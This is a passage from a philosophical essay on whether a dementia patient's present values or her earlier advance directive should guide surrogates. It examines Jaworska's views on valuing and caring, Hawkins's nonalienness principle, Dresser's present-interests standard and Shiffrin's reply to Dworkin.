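The neuroscience supports only an expectation about the usual order of losses, and patients vary. The disease reaches other regions in time, and a surrogate couldn't tell from a scan showing damage to the hippocampus whether Margo still valued anything. The inference also depends on the assumption that valuing is fairly separate from memory for events, which is safer for simple values than for complicated ones. Someone who values keeping her promises can think promises important without remembering any, but she needs to remember having made them to keep them.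 If the anatomy and a patient's own words conflicted, the words would be the better evidence.

### Two critical interests instead of one

If Jaworska is right so far, a patient in the middle stage of Alzheimer's can have critical interests. Dworkin's argument against the antibiotics then fails as he stated it, because ranking critical interests above pleasures doesn't settle the matter when there are critical interests on both sides.

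But, as Hawkins objects in a note, it doesn't follow that the present interest wins. She thinks Jaworska refutes the claim that these patients have only experiential interests, but points out that Jaworska doesn't challenge Dworkin's further assumption that past critical interests still count. The conflict is now between two critical desires instead of a critical and an experiential one, and somebody could still argue that the earlier desire overrides the later one.

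That argument might start with the patient in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, who once prized her independence above everything and now values only her ties to her family. When she refused life-prolonging treatment in advance, she could compare many things she valued, presumably including her family, and she decided that independence mattered more. Her present attachment to her family is a remnant of the values that went into that decision, and it seems odd that it should overturn the decision merely because she no longer values independence.

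Hawkins thinks past desires are never relevant to what is good for a person now, so for her the earlier desire creates no conflict. Jaworska can't give this answer, because she thinks surrogates should consult a patient's earlier values once the patient can no longer value anything. She has to explain why those values count then but not while the patient can still value things.

### Is it like any other change of values?

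Jaworska answers by comparing the patient with the rest of us. In a sentence that Franklin-Hall quotes, she says others should view the patient as "any other person whose values and commitments change over time". When a banker gives up ambition for his family, nobody who wants to do him good asks what he would have wanted when he was ambitious. Jaworska thinks we should treat a patient who still has values the same way.

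In the rest of the 1999 sentence, Jaworska claims only that a person's current values bear on what is best for her, so her earlier values could bear on it too. Hawkins finds it unclear how Jaworska would decide a case like Rupina's, but thinks the end of the paper seems to favour the current interests. Jaworska is more definite in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where she writes that a patient's present interests stay authoritative as long as the patient can value, and that conflicting earlier ones "can be set aside".

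The comparison is a strong reply to Dworkin, who already accepts that people can revise their critical interests and that the latest view counts. He and Jaworska both hold threshold views, but they disagree about which present attitudes have authority. If Jaworska has shown that local values have it, by Dworkin's own rule the surrogate should follow the patient's present values. Someone who rejects that rule can raise Hawkins's objection, but Dworkin would have to give up part of his own view to do so.

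Dworkin can resist by distinguishing local judgments from whole-life ones. The banker has changed his answer to a question he answered before, about what sort of life is worth leading, whereas the patient who values her family has answered a different question. She can consistently think that seeing her children this afternoon is worthwhile and that her life would have been better if it had ended a year ago, so her present judgment might leave her old verdict standing. The best response is probably that she refused treatment because she thought a dependent life was degrading, and if she no longer thinks so, the verdict rests on a value she no longer holds. This doesn't refute Dworkin, because the two sides disagree about whether the verdict should survive that loss, but he can't claim to be simply following her last opinion.

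A more common objection is that dementia isn't a proper way to change one's mind. BioEdge (2025) reports on an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in which three authors from the Netherlands and Germany argue that a patient doesn't choose what she forgets. The disease determines which values remain, so they think it would be a mistake to conclude that she has stopped caring about what mattered to her before. By contrast, *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* presents dementia as a transformative experience and argues that the changes in preference it produces are legitimate and deserve moral weight.

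The point about choice would also apply to people without dementia, since few people choose what they stop caring about. The banker may have lost his ambition after a heart attack, or because he got older and more tired, and we still go by what he values now. It also doesn't matter much that the patient has lost a value without gaining one, since the same can be true of the banker. If others had to keep honouring a person's old value unless it was lost for good reasons, many people would be held to convictions they abandoned years ago.

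The banker, though, remembers why he wanted to run the bank, and if a friend tells him that he is throwing away something valuable, he can consider this and say that the ambition no longer moves him. Some patients can do the same. A woman might understand that she used to dread depending on others, and say that she was wrong or that it doesn't seem so bad now. For her, Jaworska's comparison is enough, and the surrogate should treat the directive as superseded. Another patient may value her family just as sincerely but be unable to understand what independence ever meant to her. She meets Jaworska's definition because she can give reasons for what she does value and reconsider it, but she can't reconsider the value she has lost. It is much less clear that she has changed her mind about that value, and Franklin-Hall builds his own view on this difference.

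The comparison also makes it awkward to say what should happen once the patient loses the capacity to value, as she eventually will. If she has revised her values as other people do, her latest values should presumably replace the earlier ones for good. But Jaworska has the surrogate look back at that point, and Franklin-Hall asks in a note how far. He says it is more intuitive to return to the values she held before her illness, but the logic of the position seems to favour the last ones she held while ill. If the surrogate follows those last values, a directive that her attachment to her family had displaced would stay displaced even after she had forgotten her family. If the surrogate follows the values from before her illness, the directive would come back into force, which isn't what happens to the plans people abandon when they change their minds in the ordinary way.

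For patients who can't reconsider what they have lost, the conflict Hawkins describes between two critical interests remains, and someone has to weigh them. An argument of Jaworska's helps here, though she developed it for people who have declined further and no longer count as persons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she reports arguing, in unpublished work, that an earlier self's interest in the integrity of her life story is serious but limited, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well, while the present self's interest in surviving is more vital and is one she has now. If that is right about someone who can't value anything, it should be at least as convincing about a woman who wants to live because she values her family. It would justify giving her the antibiotics even if her earlier refusal still counted for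 something. But the argument depends on her life being at stake, so it gives a surrogate little help in deciding whether she should go on living at home or be allowed to give away the family silver.

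## Jaworska on autonomy, assistance and the lower threshold of caring

A daughter who stops her mother from giving away the family silver may be protecting her mother's interests and still be wronging her, because competent people have a right to make foolish choices about their property. Whether she wrongs her mother depends on whether her mother still has a right to autonomy. Dworkin thought that patients with serious dementia lose this right when they lose the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska questions whether they have lost that capacity.

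### Holding values and acting on them

Jaworska points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the capacity for autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, combines the ability to value with the ability to act on one's values "in the complex circumstances of the real world".

Many brain disorders damage the ability to act on values but leave the ability to hold them. Suppose a woman in the middle stage of Alzheimer's values her sister and thinks she ought to be with her on her birthday. She doesn't know the date and can't keep the plan in mind long enough to ring. If she set out alone, she would go to a house her sister left twenty years ago. On Dworkin's approach, her present interests can't override her earlier ones because she can't run her life according to her own values. Jaworska thinks the most important part of autonomy is its starting points, which are the values the person still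 holds.

One reason to agree with her is that other people can make up for a lost ability to act but not for a lost ability to value. The woman's son can look up the date and drive her to the party, and she will still be doing something she thinks is worth doing. If she no longer valued anything, he could still plan her afternoons, but he would have to decide for himself what was worthwhile. This argument should carry weight with Dworkin, who objected when relatives completed a man's life for him in the style they thought fit. A son who helps his mother act on her own conviction isn't doing that.

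People without dementia rely on help too. A man paralysed from the neck down needs others to do nearly everything for him, and nobody thinks he has lost his autonomy. But he directs his helpers and notices their mistakes. The woman may be unable to tell whether her son's plan serves her values, so her son does some of her thinking as well as the driving. Dworkin could insist that this thinking is part of governing oneself, and Jaworska partly agrees. In *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer’s disease*, Waissbluth quotes her as writing that valuing makes possible only "the most minimal and basic level of autonomy", and that a person needs other capacities to develop it further.

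The disagreement is then about whether this minimal autonomy is enough to give a patient's present values authority over her earlier decisions. Jaworska thinks it is. But the less a patient decides for herself, the more her surrogate's respect for her autonomy looks like ordinary concern for her good. Jaworska comes close to saying this about people who have never been competent, such as young children. She says that a surrogate should often start from what they value, but that this doesn't recreate an autonomous choice in the usual sense and the surrogate needn't treat their values as decisive. A patient with dementia may value things in much the same way as a child. If only her present abilities count, it isn't clear why her values should have more authority than the child's.

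### What the surrogate has to work out

In Jaworska's account, the surrogate has to reconstruct a decision that the patient can't make, as in substituted judgment, but he starts from the values she has today.

Suppose doctors can treat the woman's heart condition with an operation, which would keep her in a distant hospital for weeks, or with tablets that work less well. She can't compare the two, but her son knows that she thinks families should be together and that she is miserable after a day without hers. He can work out that the tablets suit her values better, unless the operation would give her years more with her family. Although she hasn't chosen the tablets herself, the choice is based on her values.

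The surrogate also has to help carry the decision out. The research volunteer who said she would help herself and others if she could is unable to find a study, sign up for it and arrive on the right day by herself. If she values taking part, somebody has to take her there. Respecting her autonomy could take up a good part of someone's week, whereas a smoker who claims a right to autonomy only asks other people to leave him alone. Jaworska says that assisting the patient is part of the surrogate's role, but that doesn't settle how much assistance a patient can claim from a tired daughter or an understaffed care home.

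### The man who wants a truck

In an example from Jaworska's 1999 paper, a man with dementia badly wants a new truck. He also values his grandchildren's financial security, and he doesn't see that buying the truck would put it at risk.

If a surrogate has to serve the man's present values, he can't simply give the man whatever he asks for. He may overrule the wish for the truck, but only if several things are true:

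- The man wants the truck but doesn't value it, or values it much less than his grandchildren's security.
- He values their security now, and not just before his illness.
- The purchase really would endanger it.
- He can't see the danger, even after someone has patiently explained it.

The surrogate should first try persuasion, and perhaps suggest a cheaper truck. If nothing works, the surrogate ought to overrule the man, because otherwise he would lose something he values for the sake of something he merely wants.

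This reason for overriding a present wish differs from Dworkin's because it doesn't appeal to anything the man decided earlier. The uncomfortable consequence is that if the man no longer values his grandchildren's security, his lifelong concern for it gives the surrogate no reason to refuse him. The surrogate could still refuse if the money is needed for something else the man values, such as staying in his own home.

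The case is also harder if the man values the truck. He might have driven one all his working life and be ashamed to depend on lifts. Jaworska says that people who have never been competent may value something that would destroy their other values, without being able to realise it, and that a surrogate should then protect those other values. It seems reasonable to extend this to the man, but his surrogate would have to judge which of his values mattered most to him, and he may never have compared them.

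Jaworska's chapter *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* discusses a patient called Lazaroff, who made a choice that contradicted values he had professed. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande thought that Lazaroff "chose badly" and suggested that doctors may be permitted to intervene in such choices. Jaworska argues that someone who contradicts his own values hasn't necessarily sidestepped his autonomy, even though it can seem that way, and that it isn't easy to judge when a person is failing to exercise autonomy.

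Dworkin's smoker supports her, since he knows that he is acting against his own interests and we still leave him alone. A surrogate can therefore overrule the man with the truck if he fails to see that his wish conflicts with his values, but not merely because they conflict. In practice it is hard to tell whether he sees the conflict. If he says "they'll be fine", he may not have followed the explanation, or he may have decided, as many grandfathers do, that he has done enough for the family. The relatives who interpret his answer may also stand to inherit the money. They should have to point to recent things he has said or done that show he values the children's security, rather than assume that he does.

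### Supported decision-making

In supported decision-making, a person with a cognitive impairment keeps the power to decide, and someone she trusts helps her understand the options, work out what she wants and communicate it. The approach began with people whose impairments are stable, and its advocates have extended it to dementia, in which the person needs more help over time.

Supporters can influence what the person wants. A nephew who helps his aunt choose where to live could talk her into preferring the home that is cheapest for him. He would still pass a test of good support based only on whether she gets what she prefers. Jaworska's distinction between wanting and valuing provides a better test, under which support is legitimate when it helps the aunt get what she values. The nephew may steer her away from an impossible plan or help her imagine a Sunday in each home, but he may not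 use the same skills to serve himself.

A person's values also help determine when a supporter should stop helping her and start overruling her. He should overrule a choice when it would defeat what she herself values and she can't be brought to see this, as with the truck, but not just because it looks unreasonable or risky to him. Few people move all at once from having support to having a surrogate, so the aunt may need the nephew to manage her money while she goes on choosing her own company.

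Support can preserve a person's capacity to value as well as serve the values she already has. If the staff of one care home regularly ask residents what they care about, that is a good reason to encourage the aunt to choose that home. If nobody asks her for months, she may stop talking about her values, and her family may conclude that she no longer has any.

None of this completely removes the worry about the nephew. He is well placed to change what his aunt wants, and he is also likely to be the person who tells everyone else what she values. A second person who knows her would be a useful check on him.

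### Valuing as part of decision-making capacity

Clinicians in the United States mostly assess decision-making capacity by four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning with it and communicating a choice. Critics think this approach is too cognitive because it ignores emotions and values. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, propose adding the ability to value as a fifth criterion.

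They mean more by it than Jaworska does. On their account, a person must have values, be able to access them, reason practically with them and act on the result. The woman who can't get to her sister's party would meet Jaworska's threshold but probably not theirs.

The two accounts don't really conflict, because Harcarik and colleagues ask who is able to make a decision, while Jaworska asks whose values should guide it when the patient can't. But the proposal wouldn't help patients like Margo decide for themselves, since a fifth criterion can only make it harder to count as having capacity. It would make more difference for someone who passes the usual four, such as a severely depressed man who understands his treatment perfectly but to whom nothing seems to matter. It also offers some protection to people with unusual values, because an assessor would have to show that they can't value properly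 and couldn't just object to what they value.

### From valuing to caring

Jaworska's own requirement still excludes patients who can no longer judge anything to be good. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), she turned to caring, which does not require such a judgment.

Jaworska was responding to Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who thought that our capacity to reflect on our own motives sets human agency apart. An addict may want a drug and also wish that he didn't want it. When he rejects the craving in this way, he still has it, but it is not fully his own. Philosophers call attitudes that are a person's own "internal", and on Frankfurt's approach they become internal only through reflection. Jaworska points out that young children and people with Alzheimer's can care about things. She argues that caring needs neither reflection nor evaluation, and that an attitude can be internal without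 them.

Caring is still much more than wanting. In *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, Franklin-Hall and Jaworska give the example of someone who cares about a university. She worries when it is in trouble, gets angry at people who harm it, feels relief when the trouble passes and would mourn if it closed. Each of these emotions makes sense only as part of the pattern, and through the whole pattern she treats the university as something that matters.

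A pattern of emotions isn't enough for caring. A person can be glad when the local team wins and disappointed when it loses, although the team isn't important to her. When she does care about something, she is always alert to changes that affect it, and her feelings about it affect her whole mood and last a long time. She also tends to see helping it as something to be done, even if she believes the help isn't worth giving.

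The lower threshold can include patients whom the 1999 definition left in doubt. Mrs. Rogoff, the former cook, never showed that she thought she could be wrong about the importance of cooking, but she didn't need to if she cared about it. A woman with almost no speech may light up when her grandchildren arrive, fret when one of them cries and search for them after they leave. That is good evidence that she cares about them, even if she can't say why they matter.

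However, caring isn't an easier test than valuing in every respect. Caring has to last, which valuing perhaps doesn't, and that is a problem for people who forget almost everything.

Moving from valuing to caring also weakens part of the reply to Dworkin. A patient who judges that her family matters has a critical interest in seeing them. If she only cares about them, she has made no judgment about what is good, so it is harder to say that she has changed her mind about a directive based on such a judgment. Still, Dworkin can't simply treat her caring as an experiential interest. A mother who cares about her son wants him to be safe, and merely feeling that he is safe wouldn't give her what she wants. Her interest in his safety fits neither of Dworkin's categories, so a surrogate can't use his rule that critical interests outrank experiential ones to decide how much it should count.

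Jaworska also argued in 2007 that the capacity to care is sufficient for the moral status of a person. If so, a patient who still cares about anything keeps that status, and others may not discount her interests as those of a lesser being. But this doesn't show that what she cares about should decide her treatment. A three-year-old who cares about his rabbit has the same status, and his parents will still take him to hospital when he would rather stay with the rabbit.

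### Doris and Debbie Hoffman

The essay on love also examines what a patient needs to remember in order to care about someone. Its main example is the documentary *Complaints of a Dutiful Daughter* (1994). The filmmaker, Deborah (Debbie) Hoffman, records her mother Doris, who is in her eighties and has Alzheimer's. Doris is astonished when Debbie tells her that she is Debbie's mother, and at other times she wonders whether they went to elementary school together. Yet she also says of Debbie and Debbie's partner, Frances, that "there's something close that's still with me and I'm grateful for it".

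The philosopher Niko Kolodny would probably say that Doris doesn't love Debbie. He thinks that loving someone partly involves believing that your relationship with them is of a valuable kind and makes your concern appropriate. He imagines a biographer who marries the woman he wrote about and then loses all memory of the relationship, though he still remembers and admires her character. Kolodny doubts that the man could still love her. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska add that a friend might then tell him he has been happily married to her for ten years. He would now have the belief that Kolodny says he needs, but we still wouldn't expect him to love her.

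Franklin-Hall and Jaworska use evidence from people with severe amnesia to argue that love does not depend on remembering particular events, so Alzheimer's need not destroy it early. H.M., a patient who could form almost no new memories of events, was told that his mother was in hospital for surgery. He soon forgot this, but a feeling that something was wrong stayed with him for days. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio studied a man who kept new information for only about forty seconds. For five days, one member of staff was friendly to him, another unfriendly and a third neutral. He recognised none of them afterwards. But when the researchers showed him a photograph of one of them beside a stranger's and asked whom he would go to for a treat, he chose the friendly one 88 per cent of the time, the neutral one 56 per cent and the unfriendly one 22 per cent.

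Franklin-Hall and Jaworska conjecture that Doris's long history with Debbie has left similar but much richer traces. Her wrong guesses about who Debbie is support this, because she suggests a classmate or a sorority sister, people she would have been close to, rather than a neighbour or a teacher. She also consciously recognises Debbie as familiar, which the man in the experiment couldn't do with his carers. His choices show that a preference can outlast memory, but preferring a friendly face is less than caring about the person. The case for Doris's love therefore depends mostly on how she behaves with Debbie.

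They give three replies to anyone who thinks love must involve valuing. First, caring is already sophisticated enough to be distinctively human, so love can be more than a brute urge without being a form of valuing. Second, Doris regards her connection with Debbie as important, since she is grateful for it. Third, she keeps trying to understand their connection, as if something must explain and justify it, though she can't say what.

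The last two replies are convincing about Doris, but they also make her a poor example of someone who cares without valuing. She can reflect on her feelings and look for reasons for them, so she may be close to meeting the 1999 definition. Only the first reply applies to a patient who can do neither.

Franklin-Hall and Jaworska accept that love loses some of its value when memory fails. Doris can't follow what happens in Debbie's career, and her love can't change as Debbie changes. She might also come to love a brusque nurse whom she mistakes for her sister. Her feelings alone could mislead her about who is close to her, but other people's responses help to correct her, because Debbie returns her affection warmly and a near-stranger would be more reserved.

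Debbie's sexual orientation had always complicated her relationship with her mother, but this improved after the illness, when Doris saw simply that Frances was kind and made Debbie happy. If Doris had once signed a document barring Frances from any part in her care, few people would want a surrogate to enforce it now, which favours Jaworska's view that present attachments should prevail. But most of us also think Doris's earlier attitude was bad, and that may partly explain why we would not want the document enforced. If she had instead lost a conviction we admire, we would probably be less sure that her present attachments should prevail.

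### Caring as an early form of autonomy

Some philosophers who accept this account of caring go further and treat caring itself as a form of autonomy. On their view, young children already have this autonomy, and people with dementia keep it after they can no longer reason well. These philosophers think it is misleading to call what such people care about mere interests. Everyone has an interest in avoiding pain, whereas caring helps make someone the particular person she is, and others shouldn't override it without a good reason.

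On this view autonomy is valuable for its own sake, so even its early or remaining forms deserve protection. The claim about its value is supported by a thought experiment in which a well-meaning adviser, who knows all your talents and desires, offers to run your life better than you can. Most people would refuse, presumably because they value running their own lives and not only having them go well. When people can't run their own lives, others therefore have a duty to help them do what they care about. This duty doesn't give them a right to informed consent, which they couldn't use, and other duties can override it. Staff might have to take the research volunteer to her study on most days but keep her at home when she is too ill.

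The thought experiment helps Jaworska less than it seems to. A patient with dementia needs someone who knows what she cares about and arranges her life accordingly, much like the adviser most people would refuse. The adviser would replace an ability people still have, while the patient's helper makes up for one she has lost. But then the help is valuable because it gets her what she cares about, and one can believe that without calling it autonomy. It is also unclear how low to set the threshold for caring, since a child may be devoted to something for a week or for an afternoon, and Seana Shiffrin sets the threshold lower still. A duty to help the patient that others must weigh against her health can justify a great deal of effort on her behalf, but it doesn't establish that what she cares about now should prevail over a directive.

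## The case for setting earlier values aside

On Jaworska's view, surrogates should set aside a patient's earlier values only while she can still value something, and should return to them when she no longer can. Other writers give weight to the patient's present interests or choices whether or not she can still value. Some argue about what is good for the patient, and others about whose choices deserve respect. Proving that the antibiotics are good for Margo would therefore not be enough to set aside her directive, which could still be binding as a decision she had the right to make.

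### Dresser and the patient's present interests

In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), Dresser argued that American courts were treating incompetent patients as if they were competent. She thought judges looked for what a patient used to want and paid too little attention to how he was doing now. One of her examples is *In re Spring*, a 1980 Massachusetts decision. Dworkin apparently had the same case in mind when he objected to relatives completing a man's life for him.

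Spring was 78 and needed dialysis. He was senile but fully conscious. Doctors testified that he was otherwise in good health and could live another five years with dialysis. The court allowed his family to stop the treatment because his wife and son said he would have wanted that, but it cited no clear evidence of what he had wanted while competent. He had accepted dialysis while apparently competent, and according to press reports, his nurses said he had told them he wanted to live. He sometimes fought the procedure, and staff then sedated him heavily.

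Most critics of the decision wanted better evidence of Spring's past wishes. Dresser's objection would apply even if the family had produced a signed refusal. She thinks the court should have asked how bad the dialysis sessions were for Spring and what he got out of the days between them. His resistance to treatment would then count as evidence about his present interests, as would his reported wish to live.

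Dresser holds that a patient's interests depend on her present physical and mental capacities. A permanently comatose patient experiences nothing, so her only interest is in regaining her capacities, and it counts for little because recovery is so unlikely. A barely conscious patient has an interest in comfort and in avoiding pain. Someone who can still respond to people and things also has an interest in doing what she enjoys. Patients can have all these interests without the ability to value. Dresser also borrows the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between what a patient likes and what contributes to her well-being, so serving a patient's interests doesn't always mean giving her what she wants. Margo would have an interest in taking the antibiotics even if she hated the taste.

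Dresser thinks courts go wrong when they credit patients with interests in dignity or privacy that they can no longer have. The judges in the Quinlan case refused to make a comatose woman "endure the unendurable", although as far as anyone knows she was not suffering. Dresser's reasoning also counts against a directive whose author wanted to avoid the indignity of dementia, if she can no longer feel that indignity. But many patients can still feel it. Mrs. Rogoff, the former cook, minded losing her kitchen, and on Dresser's account her pride would give her a present interest in how others treated her.

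Dresser points out that people often revise their idea of a life worth living after an illness or injury. A competent person can then rewrite her directive, but a person who has lost competence can't, so her directive stays the same while her interests change.

A patient's earlier wishes can conflict with her present interests whether she refused treatment or asked for it. Dworkin's Margo refused treatment in advance and now enjoys her life, but another patient might have asked for every available treatment and now find it a torment. In the *Conroy* case of 1985, the New Jersey Supreme Court said that doctors should not withdraw treatment from a patient in severe pain if he had earlier wished to be kept alive in spite of any pain. Many people who would honour Margo's refusal would probably hesitate to honour this request. If they hesitate, respect for past decisions can't be their only reason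 for honouring Margo's refusal. They may also think, as many people do, that dementia is a bad way to end a life, and this view may influence their judgment about Margo.

Dresser recommends a standard of present best interests, which would require surrogates to assess systematically what the patient needs and enjoys now. She also wants courts to discuss openly whether the interests of families and society should count, since she thinks judges already consider them under other names. But someone may sign a directive partly to stop her relatives from deciding what she is worth to them, and she would lose that protection if the directive no longer governed her care. Dresser accepts some loss of control. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, a report of a later lecture, quotes her as saying that "we cannot exercise firm control over our later medical care".

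### Can a decision today serve an interest from the past?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a simple argument from Dresser's article. A surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future. It may be a pity that a patient's past interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can change that now, so trying to serve those interests is pointless.

Dworkin can reply that others can still preserve the sailor's boat for the sailor's sake, and that doctors can likewise still give Margo's life the ending she wanted.

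This is a good answer to the argument as stated. People think they have a reason to keep a promise to a dead friend, even though keeping it doesn't change the past either. But the answer shows only that a past interest can be satisfied, in the sense that the world can come to be as the person wanted, not that satisfying it does her any good. Dresser denies that it does, because incompetent patients can no longer value having exercised their rights and so get nothing from others' compliance. She says this only briefly, and Dworkin would reject it. Hawkins defends it much more fully.

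### Three ways to make Rupina's past desires count

Hawkins describes Rupina's directive so that nobody can dismiss it as a mistake. Rupina knew that Alzheimer's progresses slowly, that some patients are happy, and that refusing treatment might shorten her life by years. She refused it because she didn't like the thought of her life ending in dementia, not to escape the final vegetative stage or the terror that some patients feel. Now she is in the middle stage, enjoys most of her days and is afraid of dying. Hawkins asks only what would be good for her if she caught pneumonia, and considers three reasons for thinking that her old desire is relevant to the answer.

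One argument for following Rupina's earlier desire is that she formed it as a competent, autonomous adult. Hawkins calls this the autonomous agent response, and thinks it confuses having the right to choose with being correct about what is good for oneself. People who get what they have always wanted sometimes don't think they are better off. The tennis player John McEnroe, for example, wrote of feeling empty after he reached the top of the game. Autonomous desires are often good evidence of what will benefit a person, but Rupina likes being alive, and that is evidence on the other side.

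The self-conflict response treats the earlier and the present Rupina as parts of one life, each with its own interests. Even if death would be bad for the present part, it would be good for the earlier one, and a benefactor has to choose between them. On this view, "earlier self" refers to something that can have a claim on us and is no longer just shorthand.

Against this, Hawkins describes Fariya, who spent years wanting above all to publish her poems and then decided to become a literary critic. Critics in her circle don't take published poets seriously, and she is now glad that the poems never came out. If a friend had them published for the sake of the young poet she once was, he would harm Fariya. Most people would also say that the young poet's wishes don't count at all here, not that they count but are outweighed.

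Hawkins adds that if we did weigh the earlier part against the present one as we weigh separate people, the earlier part would lose. Suppose a foundation asks you to give a sum of money to one of two strangers, who would benefit equally. If you learn that one is dead, and that the money would go towards something he used to want, the living one has a much stronger claim. The earlier Rupina is more like the dead stranger. Defenders of the earlier Rupina can't say that the present one counts for less because she has dementia, since we would never harm one person with dementia to benefit somebody else. And even if they found a way to rank the two parts, they would have shown only which part to favour, not what is good for Rupina.

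The life-object response, as Hawkins calls it, avoids this last problem. On this view, a life is also an object with its own shape or theme, and it is good for a person if the whole turns out well. Dworkin compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play. He suggests that if a woman has always fought against hopeless odds, it may be better for her to fight death to the end, even while unconscious. Rupina's past desire then matters because it shows what sort of life she was trying to make. Since the whole life is hers, a better ending is better for her, and not just for some earlier part of her life.

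Hawkins takes this response most seriously, and she admits that Fariya's case doesn't refute it. Suppose Fariya develops a brain tumour soon after changing careers, so that poetry will be the main achievement of her life. Publishing the poems might give that life a better shape by her old standard. Most people still think it would do her no good, and a life-object theorist can agree, because Fariya rejected the old standard for herself. Rupina gradually forgot her old standard without ever rejecting it, so Hawkins needs an argument that applies even to someone who hasn't changed her mind.

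### The nonalienness principle

Her argument rests on what she calls the nonalienness principle. Something is intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if, at that time, she responds positively to it or would if she were aware of it. The response may be a feeling, such as pleasure, or a favourable judgment. A positive response is necessary but not sufficient, so people can respond positively to things that do them no good.

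The word "intrinsically" limits the principle to what is good for a person for its own sake. Broccoli isn't good in that way for a child who hates it, but it keeps her healthy enough to play football, which she loves. If broccoli led to nothing she would ever respond to, we might doubt that it was good for her at all. The principle also allows for ignorance. A tennis player with an undetected tumour may already be badly off, because he would be devastated if he knew. But the principle doesn't depend on how he would respond if he were wiser or more rational than he is. Hawkins wants a person's good to be able to engage her as she is, with her limitations.

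Hawkins thinks most theories of well-being already respect this principle. Hedonists do, since nobody is indifferent to pleasure while feeling it. Many philosophers who define a person's good by her desires now appeal to the desires she would have if fully informed, partly because of people like McEnroe, who got what they wanted and found it unrewarding. Philosophers who believe that some things are good whatever anyone wants often add that a person has to enjoy or appreciate them.

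Someone could avoid the principle by saying that a well-shaped life is good for a person at no particular time. Hawkins finds this idea too strange to accept without a strong reason. Even goods that concern a whole life seem to be good for a person at a particular time. If a woman wants a life of ever greater successes and will settle for nothing less, her wish comes true just before she dies, when nothing can spoil the pattern.

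Rupina wouldn't welcome being left to die of pneumonia, however well her doctors explained it to her. Letting her die could still be a good choice if it saved her from later suffering, but she is likely to go on enjoying her life for some time. So Hawkins concludes that antibiotics are best for her.

On this view, it makes no difference why a person has changed. Rupina's dislike of dementia could stop bearing on her good without her reconsidering it. Her past can still be a useful guide to what she would enjoy. A patient who has forgotten that she taught music may find great satisfaction in playing the piano if someone sits her down at one, but the playing is good for her because she enjoys it now.

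Hawkins's account has an advantage over Jaworska's, which leaves it unclear how far back a surrogate should look once a patient stops valuing anything. For Hawkins, the surrogate never consults the patient's earlier values in deciding what is good for her. Even at the very end, her good depends on what she can still respond to, which may be only warmth and a familiar voice.

One of Dworkin's two possible replies is to keep his verdict about the sailor and reject Hawkins's principle. Hawkins accepts that her principle rules out benefits and harms after death, since the dead don't respond to anything. Anyone certain that saving the boat is good for the dead sailor therefore has a counterexample. But it is a weak one, because people can look after a dead man's boat out of love or loyalty without believing that this benefits him.

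Dworkin's other possible reply is harder to answer. He could accept the principle and say that an early death is good for Rupina at the time when she wanted it. While competent, she would have been pleased to learn that her life would not end in long dementia, and what the doctors do now determines whether that was true. The principle alone doesn't rule this out, so Hawkins has to assume that acting for Rupina's benefit means improving her life from now on. She seems to assume this, since she tells us to balance Rupina's present interests against her future ones and leaves out her past. The assumption is natural, but it is close to the one Dresser began with, and the principle doesn't prove it.

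Hawkins doesn't claim that living longer is good for everyone with Alzheimer's, since many are frightened or anxious much of the time. Her principle might even favour letting a terrified patient die despite that patient's earlier request for every treatment. She also takes no position on whether respect for autonomy requires Rupina's doctors to follow the directive. Dworkin had argued that autonomy and well-being both favour following it. If Hawkins is right, the two conflict, and a surrogate who refuses the antibiotics has to admit that he is respecting Rupina's decision even though doing so is bad for her.

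### Shiffrin and the exercise of a will

In a 2004 reply to Dworkin, Seana Shiffrin challenges the claim that only the directive expresses Margo's autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, a central point of autonomy is to let people control their experience through their own choices. Someone can do that without having a view of her whole life or judging anything to be good. A patient who pushes away the porridge and reaches for the toast is exercising her will, and this already gives others a reason to go along with her.

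The reason doesn't depend on her getting a better breakfast. If a nurse forces a man into the jumper he was about to choose, he has still lost something. *Advance decisions in dementia*, an article on conflicts between past and present wishes, similarly bases a right to present autonomy on the "sense of liberty" that autonomy gives patients. The article also argues that Dworkin could keep his integrity view of autonomy without precedent autonomy. If so, his case for the directive would depend much more on his argument from well-being, which is the one Hawkins attacks.

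The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Dworkin's side could reply that controlling one's experience matters, but expressing one's values matters differently and more than expressing mere preferences. On this view, a decision that expressed a person's values should override a later preference that conflicts with it.

Values plausibly matter more than preferences when one person has both at once, as when a man wants a truck but values his grandchildren's security. It is less clear that a value someone used to hold outweighs a preference she has now. Parents often overrule a toddler's will, but they do it for his sake, and it would be odd to overrule him because somebody with a richer mind had other values. Dworkin would say that Margo's case differs because the earlier values were her own. But the dispute is about whether those values can still govern her, and the greater importance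 of values doesn't settle that.

Shiffrin's view also gives less guidance about life-saving treatment than about everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast. Margo, as philosophers describe her, never chooses to go on living. If she spits out antibiotics because they are bitter, she is exercising her will, and the result is the one she requested in her directive. A surrogate who crushes the tablets into her jam has to justify it by appealing to her welfare. Rupina's fear of dying is a better example for Shiffrin because it at least concerns the decision her doctors face.

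Carter proposes a standard between a bare preference and a considered life plan. She wants surrogates to work out what the patient authentically prefers from both her current settled dispositions and her past decisions, and she would overrule a directive like Margo's when the treatment is painless and would save her life. Dworkin could reply that a value expressed in dementia isn't the patient's own, because she can no longer fit it into a coherent life. Carter answers that nobody's life is that coherent, and that we shouldn't want it to be. At eighteen she was sure her life would be incomplete without a career in music, but she gave up the idea after reflecting on it and noticing how bad her band was. Her example shows that breaking with old plans can be good. But she broke with hers by thinking about them, which many patients can't do, so the example doesn't show that a break caused by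 forgetting is equally authentic.

### How far does authority over one's future extend?

A directive might be a real exercise of autonomy and still try to control too much. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil questions how far anyone has authority over a future incompetent state. In *Vices in Autonomous Paternalism*, Um also asks how far, and under what conditions, people may limit the liberty or agency of their future incompetent selves. Um points out that this question is separate from whether the patient is still the same person and whether directives extend her autonomy.

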